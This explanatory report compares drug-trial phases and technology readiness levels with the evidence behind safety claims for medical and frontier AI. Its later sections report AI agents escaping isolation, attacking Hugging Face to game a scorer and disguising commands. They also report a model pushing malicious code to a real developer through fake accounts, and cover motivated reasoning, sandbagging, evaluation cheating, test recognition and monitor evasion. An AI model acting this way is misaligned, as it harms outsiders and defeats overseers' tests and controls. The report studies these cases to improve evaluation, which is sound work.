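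A single successful trial is stronger evidence when the drug was already likely to work. Suppose 1,000 drugs each enter a final trial that passes 90% of those that work and about 2.5% of those that don't. If 500 of them work, 450 good drugs and about 12 useless ones pass, so fewer than 3% of the successes are false. If only 100 work, 90 good drugs and about 22 useless ones pass, so one success in five is false. In draft guidance published in June 2026, the FDA similarly says that the usual threshold may be too lenient for a drug that seemed unlikely to work, while strong prior evidence may justify accepting a weaker result.

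The draft is not binding, and the FDA took comments on it until 22 September. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), it may mean that the FDA has to justify any request for a second trial. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior FDA officials had raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

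Qutenza shows what a second trial can catch. If a company had run only the first HIV trial, it would have had one positive result, backed by successful trials in a related kind of nerve pain. The draft lists trials in a closely related condition as a possible source of confirmatory evidence, but the FDA might still have refused, since it also considers how similar the two conditions are.

### How often early success fails to last

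Roughly 9 in 10 drugs that enter human trials are never submitted to the FDA for approval, according to the FDA's 2017 report. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* found that even among drugs that reach late-stage development, about half fail during or after their pivotal trials, mostly because of concerns about safety, effectiveness or both. If sponsors could advertise drugs as safe and effective on entering phase 3, perhaps half of those claims would turn out to be wrong or unproven. Readers of medical journals might not notice, because most studies of failed drugs are never published there.

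In the FDA's 22 cases of promising results that were not borne out, phase 3 trials failed to confirm effectiveness in 14, safety in one, and both in seven. FDA staff picked the cases as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

One of the seven was torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug meant to prevent heart attacks and strokes. Heart disease tends to be less common in people with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, and more common in people with more LDL. Torcetrapib blocks an enzyme that moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL. In phase 2 it raised HDL and lowered LDL, although some patients' blood pressure rose slightly. Jeff Kindler, a Pfizer executive, said it might be "one of the most important developments in our generation".

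Phase 3 enrolled more than 15,000 people at high risk of heart disease, who took a statin plus either torcetrapib or a placebo. Cholesterol again improved in the torcetrapib group, but those patients were 25% more likely than the placebo group to suffer a major cardiac event and 58% more likely to die of any cause. The trial stopped three years early. Pfizer had reportedly spent more than $800 million on the drug.

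Phase 2 supported the claim that torcetrapib improves cholesterol levels, and phase 3 confirmed it. Evidence that this improvement would reduce heart attacks was missing, and more trials measuring only cholesterol would not have supplied it. A single trial that counted heart attacks was enough to expose the problem, so torcetrapib doesn't support requiring two trials. However, it weakens the case for accepting a good biological explanation in place of a trial.

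Other products failed because their phase 2 trials were too short. Bitopertin, a drug for schizophrenia, reduced symptoms such as social withdrawal by 25% relative to placebo in an eight-week study of more than 320 patients. Three phase 3 studies then followed more than 1,800 patients for a year or longer, and two found no significant benefit.

### Trial phases for medical AI

Several researchers have adapted these phases to AI. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, describe five phases, numbered 0 to 4. In phase 0, developers find out what clinicians need, check the data and measure an algorithm's accuracy. In phase 1, they adjust the algorithm to its setting, for example by deciding how many false alarms to accept for each case it catches, and test whether users understand it. In phase 2, the intended users try it under controlled conditions.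 Phase 3 is a large trial of whether patients do better, and phase 4 is surveillance after release.

Their phase 3 compares doctors who have the tool with doctors who don't, because such a tool affects patients mostly through doctors' decisions. An accurate tool will achieve nothing if doctors ignore it, and may do harm if they trust it too much. By this standard, Epic's published figures for its sepsis model were early-phase evidence, even though the model was widely used. A phase 3 trial would have tested whether the alerts saved lives.

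Some medical AI has also succeeded in one phase of testing and failed in a later one. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes software for diabetic eye disease that matched specialists' accuracy on stored images but failed when used in Thailand. Poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or time out, which disrupted the nurses' work.

In 2025, Jacqueline You, Tina Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues proposed a framework for health systems that want to deploy AI widely. It has four phases (safety, efficacy, effectiveness and monitoring), which Clinical Leader (2026) describes as adapted from the four phases of clinical research. In medical research, efficacy usually means benefit under favourable conditions, such as a trial with well-trained staff, and effectiveness means benefit in ordinary practice. By those definitions, the Thai clinics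 showed a gap in effectiveness that a study of stored images could not have found.

These frameworks are mainly research plans. Park and colleagues recommend that developers ideally not evaluate their own tools, especially in the later phases, but they set no rule for what a developer may advertise after each phase. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review, comes closer to such a rule by grouping studies of medical AI by the claims they can reasonably support. It does this because writers often cite very different studies as if they all supported the same claim about deployment. It does not rank the studies by quality, so a good laboratory study remains good evidence for a claim about the laboratory.

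### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug is a fixed molecule, so the tablet a patient takes in ten years should match the one in the trial, but software changes, sometimes within weeks. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a system that keeps learning may need re-evaluation in several phases at once, which removes much of the reason for ordering the phases. Some AI models can also detect that they are being tested, which a molecule cannot do.

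The number of uses is a bigger problem. A drug trial tests one use, and a sponsor usually has only a few in mind. People ask a general-purpose model to draft contracts, explain test results, write software and comfort them after a death. Testing 1,000 such uses would cost $30 billion at $30 million each, the lowest price Prasad and Makary give for a pivotal trial. Trials of software may be far cheaper, but nobody could list all the uses in advance.

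Some claims about AI could never reach phase 3. For example, researchers cannot recruit terrorists to test whether a model's safeguards would stop them from making a biological weapon. Drug law faces a similar problem when human trials of a treatment's effectiveness would be unethical or impractical. Its "Animal Rule", which Arnold & Porter describe, lets the FDA rely on animal studies for certain products of this kind. The precedent is useful because it treats the lack of human evidence as an exception that must be justified.

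In one respect, software is easier to test than a drug, because a silent trial keeps the software's output from affecting patients' care. Testing a drug in people requires exposing some of them to it.

### Staging the claim instead of the product

In drug law, a product can be at several stages at once, whereas the objection about countless uses depends on the product moving through the phases as a whole. Qutenza was on sale for shingles pain while researchers were still testing it for HIV pain, and success with the first did not show that it worked for the second. A general-purpose model could likewise have years of monitored use to support a claim about summarising meetings, a bounded pilot for one about non-prescription medicines, and only laboratory tests for one about insulin doses. The developer would need evidence for the claims it chose to make, not for every use somebody might find.

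A claim can also name the model version it covers, which helps when the model is updated. Drug manufacturers change their products too. Olanzapine was already an approved treatment for schizophrenia when its maker developed a long-acting injection. Phase 3 trials of the injection revealed a safety problem, and the FDA added a requirement to monitor patients. But the 2026 draft guidance allows a sponsor to rely on what is known about an approved drug when it seeks approval for a new dose or population, if there is a scientific justification. An AI developer could make a similar argument for applying results from one model version to the next, but it would have to make the argument for each new version.

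Limiting claims at each stage doesn't stop people from using a product for purposes its maker never mentions. Drug law largely avoids this problem by also restricting access. A company can't sell an unapproved drug even if it makes no claims about it, and a patient who wants a prescription drug for an unapproved use has to persuade a doctor first. No US law requires a general-purpose AI model to have approval before release, although some bills in Congress would. A developer could therefore make no medical claims while millions of people asked its model about their medicines, and a rule about claims would not restrict it.

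## Technology readiness levels and their versions for machine learning

Drug law can limit a company's claims partly because it also controls what the company may sell. Technology readiness levels are the other main precedent for matching claims to evidence, but they mostly lack that legal force. NASA devised them to help engineers and managers judge how close a new technology was to use in space. A NASA researcher proposed a seven-level scale in 1974. According to the National Academies Press' *NASA Technology Readiness Levels*, a white paper extended it to nine levels in 1995. The US Department of Defense and companies in aerospace, electronics, and oil and gas now use the scale too.

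### The nine levels

| Level | What exists | Where it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published research on basic principles | Nowhere yet |
| 2 | An idea for an application | Nowhere yet |
| 3 | Separate elements of the technology | Laboratory |
| 4 | A rough assembly of the basic parts | Laboratory |
| 5 | A better assembly, with realistic supporting parts | Relevant environment |
| 6 | A prototype close to the final design | Relevant environment |
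| 7 | A prototype at or near the planned system | Real operating environment |
| 8 | The finished system | Tests across the expected conditions |
| 9 | The finished system | Real missions |

A "relevant environment" reproduces the conditions of real use that engineers think are most likely to make the technology fail. For a spacecraft part, these might include radiation.

Higher levels on the scale require a more complete system and a test environment closer to real use, but the two don't always change together. Between levels 5 and 6, engineers replace a rough assembly with a prototype but can keep testing in the same kind of environment. Between levels 6 and 7, the main change is that testing of the prototype moves to the real environment.

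Levels 3 to 6 all belong to the evidence stage of tests and simulations, while level 9 covers everything from the first successful missions to decades of routine service. The scale therefore divides the work before real use finely but makes almost no distinctions after it begins, when the companies in the earlier cases made their disputed claims. Level 8 can also mislead, because software can reach it by performing all its functions in "simulated operational scenarios", according to the definitions in the National Research Council's *A Constrained Space Exploration Technology Program* (2008). An earlier prototype should have worked in the real environment, but the finished software may not have yet.

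### How assessors assign a level

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) sets out a five-step procedure. A programme's managers write a plan and recruit a team of assessors, generally three to five experts from outside the programme. The team confirms which technologies are critical, assigns each a readiness level and writes a report. Officials then use the report to decide whether the programme should go ahead.

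A technology is critical if the system needs it and it is either new or used in a new way. Assessors can easily overlook a familiar technology that is used in a new way. In 2015, the US Navy assessed a $126 billion programme to build 12 missile submarines. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Navy had not listed several critical technologies, and so had understated the technical risk.

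To rate a technology, assessors read test reports, interview the people who ran the tests, and check whether the tested item and its surroundings were realistic enough for the level. They also check whether the testers repeated the test enough times for the result to be statistically significant. If the evidence is insufficient, they ask for more or decline to give a rating. When a programme manager disagrees with a rating, the report includes both views and the evidence for each. GAO mentions anecdotal reports that managers have influenced ratings under budget or schedule pressure.

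### What immature technology cost

By law, a major US defence programme normally can't begin full development until an official certifies that its technology has worked in a relevant environment, which corresponds to level 6. GAO recommends waiting for level 7, except where testing in the real environment is impractical, as it can be in space.

This advice draws on case studies in GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999). The Comanche helicopter programme began with technologies at levels 3 to 5. Its costs grew by 101% and its schedule slipped by 120%. An anti-tank munition programme with technologies at levels 2 and 3 saw its costs grow by 88% and its schedule slip by 62%. A Hughes satellite with solar cells at level 6 and a Jaguar car with cruise and voice controls at level 8 had no cost growth or delay.

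Four products can't show how much of the difference was due to immature technology. The two weapons were probably more ambitious than the car, and GAO notes that changes to the Comanche's scope and funding also contributed. But later programmes fit the pattern. The US Army had spent five years and $12 billion on Future Combat Systems, a set of 14 weapon systems and a network, when GAO reported that 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature. The programme was cancelled in 2011, for several reasons. A weather satellite programme began with only 1 of its 14 critical technologies mature, and further testing showed that one technology was less mature than previously thought.

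All of these findings concern money and time. They don't show that products built from mature technology injure fewer people.

### The machine-learning version

Software fits the original scale awkwardly. It has no physical properties to measure, as GAO's experts pointed out, and NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a page of definitions, acknowledges that information systems need more precise categories. Machine learning adds a further difficulty, because a model's behaviour depends on data as well as code. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, adapted the scale to take account of this. Their levels run from 0 to 9:

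- Levels 0 to 2 are research, from a mathematical idea to experiments on sample or simulated data.
- At levels 3 and 4, the team builds a prototype and tries it on real data from possible applications.
- At levels 5 and 6, the team turns the prototype into a product and checks how well it copes when the data change.
- At levels 7 and 8, the team connects the product to existing systems and tests the final version, partly through shadow deployment.
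- Level 9 is deployment, with continuous monitoring.

Level 9, the top level, is easier to reach in the machine-learning version than in NASA's. NASA requires a record of successful missions, but a machine-learning system reaches level 9 when it goes live. A developer who advertised a "level 9" system could therefore mean one with years of successful use or one that had just launched.

A review panel must approve a project before it moves up a level, and the panel grows as the project advances. At level 0 the only reviewer is the head of the research team. Engineers join at level 3, and by level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the product. Each review includes an ethics checklist.

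The team records its evidence on a "TRL Card", which it updates at each level. One example card describes level 4 software that helps experts examine brain tissue. The card gives an accuracy above 97% on the five main brain cancers and lists the conditions behind that figure. The images must come from exactly the same sensors as the training images, a human expert must take part, and nobody has validated the software for other diseases. A hospital with a different scanner could learn from the card, but not from the level alone, that the 97% might not apply to it.

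Projects can also move back down. A team may discover a flaw when it joins components, or a panel may send a component back for more research. Any change to a component of a deployed product returns that component to level 7 or lower, so the team has to repeat the integration tests. In a NASA project that uses cameras to detect meteors, a new training technique looked promising at level 8. The team moved the technique back to level 7 and saved it for the next version to avoid delaying the rest of the project.

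Lavin and colleagues support their method with case studies of projects that used it. They don't compare these projects with similar ones that didn't use it, so it is hard to tell how much the levels helped.

### The lowest-component rule

Both GAO and Lavin and colleagues rate a group of components at the level of its least mature member. Suppose a clinic is developing an assistant with four components, and rates them on the machine-learning scale:

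| Component | Evidence from this clinic | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Drug database | Years of monitored use by staff | 9 |
| Dose calculator | Shadow deployment alongside pharmacists | 8 |
| Language model | Tests after connection to the clinic's systems | 7 |
| Emergency detector | Trial on stored messages from real patients | 4 |

The average is 7, which makes the product seem close to launch. Under the lowest-component rule, the assistant is at level 4, because a patient who describes chest pain depends on the detector for safety. Bringing the detector up to level 7 would raise the assistant's rating to 7, while a better language model wouldn't change it.

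Lavin and colleagues suggest that a team adopting a ready-made image recognition model could start it at level 3. Likewise, the language model isn't at level 9 here just because it is widely used elsewhere.

The lowest component level is best treated as an upper limit on the system's level, since four mature components can still fail together. For example, the language model might shorten "my chest feels tight and my arm hurts" to "mild discomfort" before the detector reads it. Lavin and colleagues describe a similar problem in a recycling app, most of whose components had already worked in other projects. A slight decline in the app's image recognition might barely affect the next step, where the user adds information, so it could go unnoticed until an unusual image made the whole app fail.

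### Trusted autonomy in space

The US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, set up a group to study spacecraft that make some of their own decisions. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) describe the group's two scales in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*. They argue that ordinary technology readiness levels suit autonomous systems badly, partly because decision-making is harder to measure than weight or power, and partly because operators hand authority to the system and have to decide how far to trust it.

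One scale rates the readiness of the autonomous system, including how thoroughly engineers have tested it and how well operators can work with it. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the scale with a hypothetical satellite that learns to dock with another. At level 7, a real satellite in orbit approaches a simulated partner, so a mistake can't cause a collision. At level 8, two real spacecraft approach each other in phases, and the software requests permission before each phase. Level 9 requires success in several programmes.

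The other scale rates trust, meaning whether people find the system's performance acceptable and understandable. Levels 1 to 4 concern trust among the system's designers and testers. Operators judge the system in simulation at level 5 and in real use at level 7. Level 8 adds conditions known to cause errors, and level 9 requires acceptance by the whole community of operators.

A large gap between the two ratings is a warning that operators either trust an immature system too much or trust a mature one too little, which may leave a useful tool idle. The trust rating alone is weak evidence of safety, because operators can be wrong. Hobbs and colleagues note that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then quickly lose trust when it makes an error. Marketing can also affect trust. A name such as "Full Self-Driving" may raise drivers' trust in a car without any change to its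 software.

### Maturity is not safety

A system can reach the highest readiness level and still be dangerous. A munition that reliably destroys tanks, for example, is a mature technology. An AI model that finds security flaws in software becomes more useful to attackers as well as defenders as it gets more reliable.

Readiness levels measure safety only if the system's requirements include it. A level 8 rating means that the finished system has met its requirements in tests. This is evidence about safety if the requirements include, for example, a maximum rate of missed emergencies, but not if they cover only speed and cost. GAO states that a readiness assessment does not assign a level of risk to a project.

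A single number also doesn't show which claim the tests addressed. An assistant at level 7 on NASA's scale has worked in a real clinic, but the number doesn't show whether anyone tested its advice on doses, its protection of private records or its response to reports of chest pain, and it doesn't include an error rate. Hobbs and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that the scale loses meaning and causes confusion as it spreads beyond space technology.

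Some engineers have added separate scales for what the levels leave out. In 2006, a laboratory at the Stevens Institute of Technology introduced a method that uses "integration readiness levels" to rate how well components work together. Other scales cover manufacturing, data and human factors, and the top level of the human factors scale includes monitoring for errors and accidents. With separate ratings, a buyer could see that an assistant's code is mature but that the clinic's staff haven't learned to use it. However, the Stevens method then combines its ratings into one number for the whole system, which can hide the weak point again.

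These scales don't estimate how likely or severe a harm would be. According to GAO, a readiness assessment identifies gaps in the evidence, which a separate risk assessment can then quantify. Lavin and colleagues' method includes a risk calculation, in which the team multiplies the probability that a component fails by its value on a scale from 1 to 10. If the emergency detector fails 5% of the time and has a value of 10, its risk is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. If a tool that looks up opening hours fails 20% of the time and has a value of 1, its risk is 0.2. The calculation doesn't use the readiness level, so a mature component can have a high risk. Other researchers replace the single score with a matrix that rates each claim separately.

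### Applying the levels to claims

The lowest-component rule is more useful when applied to a claim instead of a whole product. The claim that the assistant correctly calculates the maximum dose depends on the clinic's database, calculator and language model, so its evidence is at level 7. The claim that the assistant is safe for patients also depends on the emergency detector, so its evidence is only at level 4. The developer could make the narrower claim while still testing the detector.

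A claim could also have an expiry date. Experts told GAO that a readiness rating stays valid for one to six months, depending on how quickly the technology changes. For an assistant built on another company's model, even a month may be too long. The rule that a changed component moves back to a lower readiness level would help, but only if the developer knew the model had changed.

Government assessors can also demand test reports before they accept a rating, whereas a clinic buying an AI product may have to rely on the developer's own rating. GAO found that organisations define "simulated", "relevant" and "operational" environments differently, so a developer could choose easy test conditions, call them relevant and claim level 6. GAO's list of evidence for that level requires an account of how the test environment differed from the real one. A developer could partly address the problem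 by publishing the same account next to its claim.

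## What tests and simulations before release can support

When a company releases a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models), few people outside the company have used it. The company's safety claims at release rest mostly on laboratory tests and simulations, which provide evidence at levels 3 to 6 on NASA's scale. The company usually reports the results in a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, covers the model's dangerous capabilities, its behaviour in simulated work, attempts to get past its safeguards, and evaluations by outside bodies.

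### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network. A behaviour test measures whether it does something it shouldn't when nobody has asked it to, usually by giving it a simulated job with an obstacle or a temptation. In red-teaming, people or programs attack the model's safeguards to see whether they hold. Good results on one kind of test don't imply good results on another, since a model that never attempts an attack may still be able to carry one out.

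OpenAI built a behaviour test after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and told customers they could delegate tasks to it with greater confidence. An aligned model reliably acts as intended, including by respecting the limits it has been given.

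The 0% describes the result of one test. The advice to customers is about their own tasks, so it needs evidence that the result holds in other settings. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a different simulated test in which Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs. OpenAI had already added a caution to its system card six days after publishing it. According to OpenAI's change log, the new text explains that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

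Claims about safeguards depend on the skill of the attackers who tested them. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates "universal jailbreaks", prompts that get past safeguards on a wide range of requests, even in the best-defended systems. A red team that found no jailbreak in January had not tried this technique, so its result would need updating.

### From a score to "below the threshold"

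Many developers have a frontier safety framework, a published policy that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and lists the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. OpenAI's thresholds include "High" and "Critical". According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both of its November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities. It rated Astra High for AI self-improvement and Sol below High.

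A rating of High sounds like a warning, but it also contains a reassurance, because it implies that the model has not reached Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate evaluations for the High and Critical levels of biological capability. Whichever level is at issue, the argument that a model falls below it looks roughly like this:

1. The model completed 2 of 50 test tasks.
2. A model with the dangerous capability would have completed many more.
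3. The testers got as much out of the model as a determined user could.
4. The model did not deliberately underperform.
5. Therefore, the model lacks the dangerous capability.

Only the first line is a test result. The second is a judgement about the test, which experts can support by showing what someone with the real skill would score. The third is a premise that the sentence "we found no dangerous capability" leaves out. The sentence means little without it, because testers could truthfully write the same words after looking for an afternoon or for three months.

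If a model completes a dangerous task on 2% of its attempts, there is an 82% chance that testers who make ten attempts will see only failures. With 200 attempts, the chance falls below 2%. Better tools, clearer instructions and more computing time may also raise the success rate. Standard evaluations limit how much computing an AI agent may use, but an attacker with a large budget would not be bound by that limit. UK AISI found that raising these limits changes both the measured capability and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve.

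Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is harder to rule out through testing effort alone. UK AISI tested ten methods of detecting it in 2025. Scores can also be too high, because a model that finds the answer key gets a high score without having the skill. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone therefore has to read the records of successful runs before the score can support a claim that the model is dangerous.

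A safety case makes these premises explicit by setting out each step from evidence to claim. In 2024, UK AISI published a template for the part of a safety case that argues a system has no offensive cyber capabilities, a type of "inability" argument. A reviewer who thinks the testers gave up too early can then dispute the premise that they tried hard enough.

An inability argument stops working once the model has the capability, so the developer has to argue that its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI reached that point with GPT-6 Astra when it concluded that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* lists the protections that followed, which include stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does, and an alignment evaluation that can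 block internal use. A developer needs evidence that each protection works, so it has more claims to support once a model passes a capability threshold.

### When a simulator's verdict counts

Capability tests can often use fixed tasks, but behaviour tests need a world for the model to act in, and their results depend on whether that world responds as the real one would. Roboticists have the same problem when they test a policy, the program that chooses a robot's actions. Engineers used to build simulators from known physics and check them against recordings. Many now use "world models", AI systems trained on video to generate what happens next, but they have no recordings of those generated futures to check them against.

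*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a five-level ladder for deciding when such a simulator's verdict on a policy is admissible as evidence. A simulator must satisfy each level before moving to the next.

| Level | What developers must show about the simulator | What its verdict supports |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Its video is realistic and stable | Nothing about the policy |
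| L1 | Different actions produce correspondingly different outcomes | Nothing about real behaviour |
| L2 | It reacts realistically within a declared range of conditions and for a limited time, and refuses to judge cases outside that range | A verdict within the declared range |
| L3 | When something fails at or beyond the edge of the range, they can tell whether the simulator or the policy was at fault | The same verdict, with an explanation of failures beyond the range |
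| L4 | Results in simulation correlate with real results within the range | A verdict that counts as evidence of safety within the range |

The limits at L2 matter because a world model learns from actions that somebody took. Recordings of human drivers show very few cars turning sharply towards a wall. If the software under test does that, a simulator trained on those recordings has little data for predicting the outcome, yet its prediction may look as realistic as the rest of the video. Oefinger and colleagues checked two driving simulators against the lower levels and found that the one with the better-looking video was worse at following the car's actions.

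The ladder is a proposal, derived mainly by analogy with older simulators. The paper does not test whether the levels are sufficient or in the right order. It also notes that L2 needs general methods for recognising unfamiliar conditions, which don't exist yet, and that L3 needs data on real failures, which are scarce.

The ladder concerns robots, but the same question applies when one language model simulates the websites and tools that another model is using. Such a simulator clearly responds to what the tested model does, which resembles L1. L4 would require comparing a model's behaviour in the simulation with its behaviour in reality, and developers take care to prevent models from attacking real people. In July 2026, UK AISI obtained such a comparison by accident.

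### The July incident and its replay

UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, a "capture-the-flag" challenge, in which a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with internet access on and some safety filters off to see what they are capable of. During the challenge, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project of a real software developer who had nothing to do with the test, created several fake accounts to press for the code's approval, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software that the target relies on.

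UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. The institute later reported that nobody had been harmed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs.

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this for UK AISI by replaying the incident with different information.

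In a long task, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers produced such a summary of the record up to just before Mythos 5 submitted its code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. The model resumed the task for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access supplied the responses of websites and tools. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model directly about the developer and the limits of the task. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine amounts of added information, for a total of 225 runs per model.

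With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its conduct did not change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run, counting preparations as well as attempts. When the researchers also added a section that told it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition therefore worked much better than the added facts alone, but not reliably.

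Other models showed the same inconsistency. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued attacking in circumstances where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap between answers and conduct depends partly on what the models are asked. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

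Järviniemi and colleagues also read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm. When asked whether the developer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than any other model. One was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. All the invalid justifications favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated and the attack therefore acceptable. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. This explanation is tentative because they had no access to details of the training.

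Judging by the replay, a developer who tested Mythos 5 by describing the situation and asking whether an attack would be wrong would have got mostly reassuring answers. Such a test measures the model's judgement when questioned, so a safety claim about its conduct needs a test in which it has a task to finish.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to find out whether the incident was a fluke. Each challenge had a stated target and began with a summary of failed attempts. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main reason in its chain of thought when it did not.

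| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
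| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it ran into or expected practical obstacles, so its score is weak evidence about what it would do if an attack were easier. Opus 4.8's score of 8% may be too low because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

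The model that had attacked a real person also attacked most often in simulation, which is weak evidence that simulations can predict real behavior. L4 requires a measured correlation, and one model is far from enough to establish it. All the scenarios were cybersecurity challenges, so the rates can't be applied to a model that answers customers' emails.

### Models that recognise a test

Several of these models wrote that they might be in a test. Evaluation awareness can make a test understate or overstate the danger. A model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave better than it would in real use, while one that believes its targets are simulated may attack because it expects no harm.

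GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools' responses were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for every other model. The responses were in fact fabricated, which makes GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate hard to interpret. However, Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the attacks broke the instructions even if the targets weren't real.

The newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5 in UK AISI's experiment, but they also recognised far more often that the challenge might be an alignment test. Their improvement could come from better training, better recognition of tests, or both. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the explanation. The experiment cannot settle the disagreement, because the drop in attacks and the rise in test recognition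 occurred together.

A model's chain of thought doesn't fully reveal what the model recognises. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of its runs, but identified that purpose in 45% when researchers asked afterwards. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but a developer still can't treat a model's not mentioning testing as proof that it believed the situation was real.

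The problem appears to be growing. Järviniemi and colleagues found that statements about simulation became more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (system card passages in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). More realistic tests can help, but they are hard to build. When UK AISI put an AI agent in one of its own closed test environments, the agent worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity despite the staff's initial countermeasures.

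The July incident weakens the argument that a developer can dismiss a bad test result because the model knew nothing was real. In that incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated while attacking them. OpenAI also found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, which was real work. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They don't recommend giving a good result the same weight, since a model that behaves well only when observed would also produce one.

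### "Isolated" is also a claim

Test reports often describe the agents as isolated as if this were just part of the set-up, but it is a claim about what the agents could not reach, and it can be wrong.

In early July 2026, OpenAI started cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked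 Hugging Face* (2026).

The failure of isolation harmed an outsider and also made the test less reliable as evidence. A score is meant to measure what one agent can do, but these agents shared discoveries and reached results that a single agent probably could not have. Because of this sharing, statistical methods that treat every run as a separate trial would also give misleading answers. The records were partly unreliable too, because agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined, though only on a small scale.

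Two of the investigators work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. Their study focused on 7 to 13 July and left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. It is good evidence about that week, but it was not meant to show that OpenAI had found every such incident.

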